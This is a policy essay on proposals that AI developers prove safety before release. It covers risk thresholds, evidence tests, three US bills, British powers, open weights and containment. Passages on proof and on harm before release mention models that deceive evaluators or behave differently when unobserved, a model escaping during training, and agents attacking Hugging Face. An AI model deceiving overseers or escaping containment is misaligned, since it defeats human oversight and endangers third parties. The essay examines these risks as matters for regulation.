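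Britain's order of work seems right for certificates covering a whole model, but it's too cautious for narrow claims. A laboratory can confirm that a named filter blocked 2,988 of 3,000 requests on a particular date, and withdraw that confirmation when the filter changes, without a general standard for safe AI. A government could start by licensing laboratories for a few such tests and requiring them to publish every result, while standards for broader claims are still being developed.

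## Proposals to make AI developers prove safety before release

An AI company can release a model even after an auditor publishes a damning review of it. Requiring approval before release would remove that option. In December 2026, members of the US Congress had three serious proposals for regulating the most capable models, and one of them, the MONITOR Act, would require approval outright.

### Who would set the limits

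The case for putting the burden of proof on companies draws on industries where an accident can kill many people. The designer of an American nuclear reactor, for example, must show that core damage is expected less than once in 10,000 years. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) proposes a similar rule for advanced AI. Developers would have to show that their work keeps certain risks below set limits, and could not simply rely on a lack of clear evidence of danger.

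The regulator would choose both the risks and the limits. Wasil and colleagues give these examples, purely as illustrations:

| Risk | Example limit |
|---|---|
| AI-enabled biological weapons, AI-enabled cyberattacks, or widespread loss of control over AI | 1 in 100,000 |
| Widespread discrimination, or misinformation that threatens democratic institutions | 1 in 10,000 |
| An economic shock from automation, or an unprecedented concentration of power | 1 in 1,000 |

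AI companies mostly decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable, because the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI risk framework is voluntary and doesn't specify a limit. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), Consumer Reports and other groups asked Senate leaders to ensure that the government, rather than AI companies, sets binding safety standards.

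The reactor standard covers a period of time, but Wasil and colleagues don't say whether their example limit of 1 in 100,000 applies to a year, a company or a single model. If it applied to each model, and the industry released 50 models a year that only just met it, the chance of at least one disaster over ten years would be about 1 in 200.

### What would count as proof

Wasil and colleagues would accept several kinds of technical evidence. One of these is behavioural evidence, which comes from what the model does and is stronger when the tests are numerous, varied and representative. In one experiment they recommend, called "sandwiching", a novice trains the model on a task by giving it feedback. An expert then checks whether the model has learned the task or has only learned to give wrong answers that the novice would believe. If the model gives such answers, the training method doesn't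 reliably prevent deception.

Evidence from inside a model could help when its behaviour doesn't show whether it is safe. In another proposed test, the developer receives perhaps 100 models that all give the same outputs on the chosen inputs. Some follow instructions sincerely, but an unknown number would ignore them if they judged that the evaluator wasn't paying attention. The developer must identify the deceptive models using only its tools for reading internal activity. A model therefore can't pass by recognising the test and behaving well, though deception that researchers plant may be easier to find than deception that arises by itself.

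In 2024, Wasil and colleagues knew of no finding about a model's internals that could meaningfully strengthen a case for safety. Anthropic now uses findings about internals when it audits its models, but these findings have not yet shown how much a model's behaviour changes because it recognises that it is being tested.

A developer could also offer evidence from how it built the model, ideally a mathematical proof that the model will stay within certain bounds. Researchers have produced few such proofs for frontier AI.

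The company itself would also be examined. It might have to show that thieves couldn't easily steal its model weights, that it had an emergency plan, and that its staff took safety seriously. As an example of how to assess staff attitudes, Wasil and colleagues point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose visiting experts interview staff, watch procedures and study how a nuclear plant has made past decisions.

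All of this would be useful to a regulator, but it is hard to see how anyone would turn it into a probability. Nobody can measure the chance of an AI-enabled pandemic by running a model 100,000 times. A company would have to multiply estimates, such as the chances that a capable group tries to cause one, that the model gives it decisive help, and that the attack then succeeds. If each of these three estimates could be three times too high or too low, the result could be wrong by a factor of 27. With a best estimate of 1 in 200,000, the true chance could be anywhere from about 1 in 7,400 to 1 in 5.4 million, so the company could not show that it had met a limit of 1 in 100,000.

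The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) described methods for assessing the risks of general-purpose AI as "too nascent" for good quantitative analysis. METR's criticism of Anthropic's evidence this October suggests this is still largely true for the broadest risks. In practice, a numerical limit would mainly show companies how strict the regulator intended to be, and officials would still have to use their judgement.

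Wasil and colleagues don't ask developers to prove the absence of danger, which critics often object is impossible. In a field that engineers understand well, the usual standard is that failures are rare enough and small enough. The FDA also accepted imperfect evidence when it authorised the lung software Fibresolve, but required a further study. An AI regulator could similarly approve a model for a few vetted customers first.

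If no company can show that a very capable model meets the limit, requiring prior approval amounts to banning such models until the science improves. Some supporters would welcome that. Whether it is reasonable depends mostly on how dangerous one thinks the models are, because the rule stops a company from releasing a model when nobody knows whether it is safe.

### The three proposals in Congress

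In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed requiring advanced AI systems to meet set safety criteria before companies could sell them, with the Department of Energy in charge of testing (Nextgov/FCW, *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market*, 2025).

None of the three current proposals is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), a comparison in the newsletter Transformer. Two would rely on independent verification organisations, outside bodies that check AI developers.

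| | MONITOR Act | Revised FRONTIER Act | SAFE AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Release of an advanced model | Evaluation of advanced models, with no licence needed for release | Deployment inside the company or outside it |
| Evidence | Checks by an independent verification organisation | Checks by an independent verification organisation; no binding federal safety standards | Tests by government evaluators, against standards the government sets |
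| Who decides | The new regulator | The government, if it wants to stop a model | The Commerce Secretary |
| Power to block | Refuse approval | Block a dangerous model | Block an unacceptably dangerous release; emergency orders to halt |
| If evidence is inconclusive | The model waits | Release probably goes ahead | Depends on how the final text combines the standards with the power to block |

The last row is an inference from who has to act first under each proposal, and the final wording could change it.

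Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. It is the only one of the three proposals that clearly amounts to prior approval. Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. The White House's SI Force has separately given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

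The FRONTIER Act is closer to disclosure plus a power to ban. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, backed the original bill in July. It required risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, and its duties varied with the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Its sponsors also wanted uniform national rules to avoid differing state laws. Trahan's revised version, like the other two proposals, leaves stronger state laws in place. Obernolte has not formally backed the revision.

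The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Maloy said companies should be able to show "they've done their homework" before their systems go into wide use (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). That suggests the company would bear the burden of proof. But Jacobs described the bill's emergency power as a way to stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger", and the government would presumably have to show that danger.

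Hashim and colleagues call the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three proposals but complain that most of it would not take effect for 18 months, although the emergency power would begin almost immediately. Anthropic has recently released a new version about every two and a half months, and at that rate it would release about seven more during those 18 months.

Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which Politico published in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make dangerous releases legally harder to stop than they are now.

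### What British ministers can do

British ministers appear to have no power over AI models comparable to their power to regulate and ban construction products. The Product Regulation and Metrology Act 2025 lets the Secretary of State make regulations to reduce the risks that products present, but it defines a product as a tangible item. Ministers could probably use it to regulate a toy or a robot that contains a language model. A model that people use through a website is not a tangible item, and neither is a file of weights.

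The British government said in the King's Speech of July 2024 that it would seek to place requirements on the developers of the most powerful AI models, but by the end of 2025 it had not introduced a bill. Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, reintroduced a private member's bill in the House of Lords in March 2025 to create an AI authority. Such bills rarely pass without government support. The AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with the companies that make them and has no legal power to stop a release. The government would therefore almost certainly need a new Act of Parliament to require approval before release.

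### Whether safety belongs to the model

A more fundamental objection is that an authority can't sensibly approve a model in isolation, because the model's safety depends mostly on where and how people use it. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued this in March 2024 in *AI safety is not a model property*, published in AI as Normal Technology.

They give the example of a phishing email, which might mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to click on a link. Only the web page behind the link is malicious, and the model never sees it. The only way to stop a model from writing phishing emails is to stop it from writing any emails, including honest marketing.

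They find the same difficulty with biological weapons and propaganda. Most questions someone would ask while making a biological weapon are about ordinary biology, so a model that was certain never to help would have to refuse all bioengineering requests. A propagandist can ask for accurate news summaries and add misleading context afterwards.

If this is right, an authority that judged models by what they refuse would approve some that criminals could easily misuse and hold back others for being useful. Narayanan and Kapoor would place most defences, such as email scanners and website blocklists, where attacks arrive. They would use adversarial testing mainly to warn defenders about what attackers can now do, since the answer to whether someone can misuse a model is "always yes".

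They also think outsiders should run these tests. A company that builds the best hacking tool it can from its own model may discover a danger it can't fix. It would then have to admit that it was knowingly releasing a dangerous model, so it has a reason not to look. Prior approval could make companies even less willing to look, because they would need good results to sell their products. This is a good argument for the SAFE AI Act's government testers.

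Narayanan and Kapoor apply their argument mainly to misuse. They accept that some outputs, such as child sexual abuse material, are harmful in any context, and they don't consider testing models useless. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, agrees with many of their points but argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or the place where people use it, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful.

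The case for testing the model itself is clearest for dangerous capabilities. A criminal can supply context, but can't get expert help from a model that lacks the expertise. If a model can't plan a serious cyberattack even when skilled testers turn off its filters and give it good tools, the context in which it is used matters much less. It is difficult to prove that a model lacks this ability, but a test that finds it is informative straight away. OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra met its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity describes what the model can do, and it matters wherever somebody might use the model. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves wanted early warning of models that could automate a complex cyberattack.

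A model that works against its own developer also differs from a phishing email, because the danger comes from the model and the user may be harmless.

Narayanan and Kapoor are right that no test of a model can show that every use of it will be safe, but testing the model is still useful. An authority could test the model alone for dangerous capabilities, then approve a particular product with specified filters, tools, customers and monitoring. Fire laboratories do something similar when they test a whole wall rather than just the insulation. The approval would lapse if the company removed the filters or offered the model to a wider group of customers.

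### Weights that nobody can recall

Approving a whole product doesn't work when a company publishes the model's weights. Anyone who downloads them can remove the filters, retrain the model and use it in any setting, so the authority would have to judge the model without its safeguards.

The approving body would also have to judge models with published weights correctly the first time. OpenAI could restore the previous version of GPT-4o in about a day because the model ran on its own computers. A company that has published weights can't retrieve the copies or watch for misuse by people running the model on their own machines. A ban after release would therefore achieve little, so models with published weights are the strongest case for prior approval.

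Opponents can reply that one more downloadable model makes little difference if similar ones are already available. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend measuring the "marginal risk", which is the danger a release adds to what existing models and other technology allow. In 2024 they considered it low for automatically finding software vulnerabilities and substantial for making intimate images of people without their consent. Their judgement about vulnerabilities concerned much weaker models than today's.

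Marginal risk is a fair measure for a single release but works poorly over a long series of them. If each new model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, an authority could approve every one and eventually allow a very dangerous model to be released to the public. The authority should also compare each model with a fixed starting point, as the FDA does in its example of an intensive-care alarm.

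An American or British authority also couldn't stop a company abroad from publishing a model's weights. Requiring approval at home would still reduce the number of dangerous models on the internet, but people would need defences against the rest.

### Who would do the checking

An approval system needs officials who can tell good evidence from bad. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI, would need enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release before an approval requirement could be effective. Without them, CAISI would have to delay every model or approve models it had not properly examined.

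Private verifiers could supply some of the expertise. In an endorsement of the original FRONTIER Act published on Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman, head of the policy group Fathom, argued that AI moves too fast for fixed rules. He favoured "a competitive market of independent verifiers" answerable for real-world results. But if AI developers could choose their verifiers, the verifiers would face the same commercial pressure as the British Board of Agrément.

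The Institute for Security and Technology thinks government assessment could be faster and more independent than a new private assessment industry, because there are only about five frontier AI companies. That seems right for the most dangerous capabilities, where officials may also have secret information about weapons that a private laboratory lacks. Schiff seems to have some sympathy for close supervision. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), he called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions, although his bill relies on outside verifiers for testing.

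Either arrangement would expose confidential information. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that the industry group NetChoice objected to the audits and data sharing in an earlier draft bill because they could put trade secrets at risk. Medical and chemical regulators already handle trade secrets, so strict confidentiality rules should resolve most of this objection. However, a leading AI company's secrets would be an unusually attractive target for foreign spies.

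### Small companies and slow approvals

Prior approval tends to favour large companies because much of its cost is fixed. If approval cost $10 million, a company with $50 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.02% of it, while a company with $100 million would spend 10%. Large companies could also use their experience with the regulator to shape rules that suit them.

Lawmakers can exempt small companies, and the original FRONTIER Act reserved its strictest duties for the largest developers. This works while only very rich companies can train the most capable models. But a small company might one day build an equally dangerous model, perhaps by retraining weights that a larger company has published. It would be safer to base the exemption on what a model can do, and to let small companies use a public laboratory at a reduced fee.

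The public also loses from delay, because a model that a regulator holds back can't help doctors or repair software in the meantime. Suppose a month's delay costs the public $1 billion in lost benefits, and a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion. A month of review is then worthwhile if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than 1 in 10,000. If the model already met Wasil and colleagues' limit of 1 in 100,000, a review could save at most $100 million on average, a tenth of what it would cost.

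However, nobody knows which models meet the limit until somebody has checked. The calculation also puts a price on catastrophe, which many people would refuse to do if the danger included human extinction. Still, it suggests that a regulator should examine large jumps in capability closely and deal quickly with minor updates. A change control plan like the FDA's would help with some of these.

### Harm before release

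Requiring approval before sale would not have prevented some of the most serious incidents of 2026, because they involved models that companies had not released. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face that summer, Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted the FRONTIER Act to include rules on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

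*Product safety is a poor model for AI governance* (Korzekwa, 2023) argues that many proposals for regulating AI "fail to confront the technical and strategic realities" of building it safely. A rule that applies only at release is open to that criticism. Unlike a cladding panel, which can't spread fire through a building until it is installed, a capable model with internet access can do damage from the company's own computers before release. The rule might also encourage companies to keep their strongest models for internal use, where they would need no approval.

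The SAFE AI Act meets much of this objection by requiring tests before a company deploys a model internally. Americans for Responsible Innovation and the other groups that wrote to the Senate also asked for models to be examined before internal and external deployment. But a model might escape during training, before these tests take place. The Act would therefore also let CAISI require companies to set and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and to maintain human oversight. Hashim and colleagues say that this would in effect allow CAISI to ban fully automated AI research.

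Such limits could be hard to enforce, because a company can't always predict what a training run will produce. Containment is easier to check. Before a large run starts, an inspector could confirm that the computers have no route to the internet and that the emergency shutdown works, without having to decide whether the finished model would be safe.
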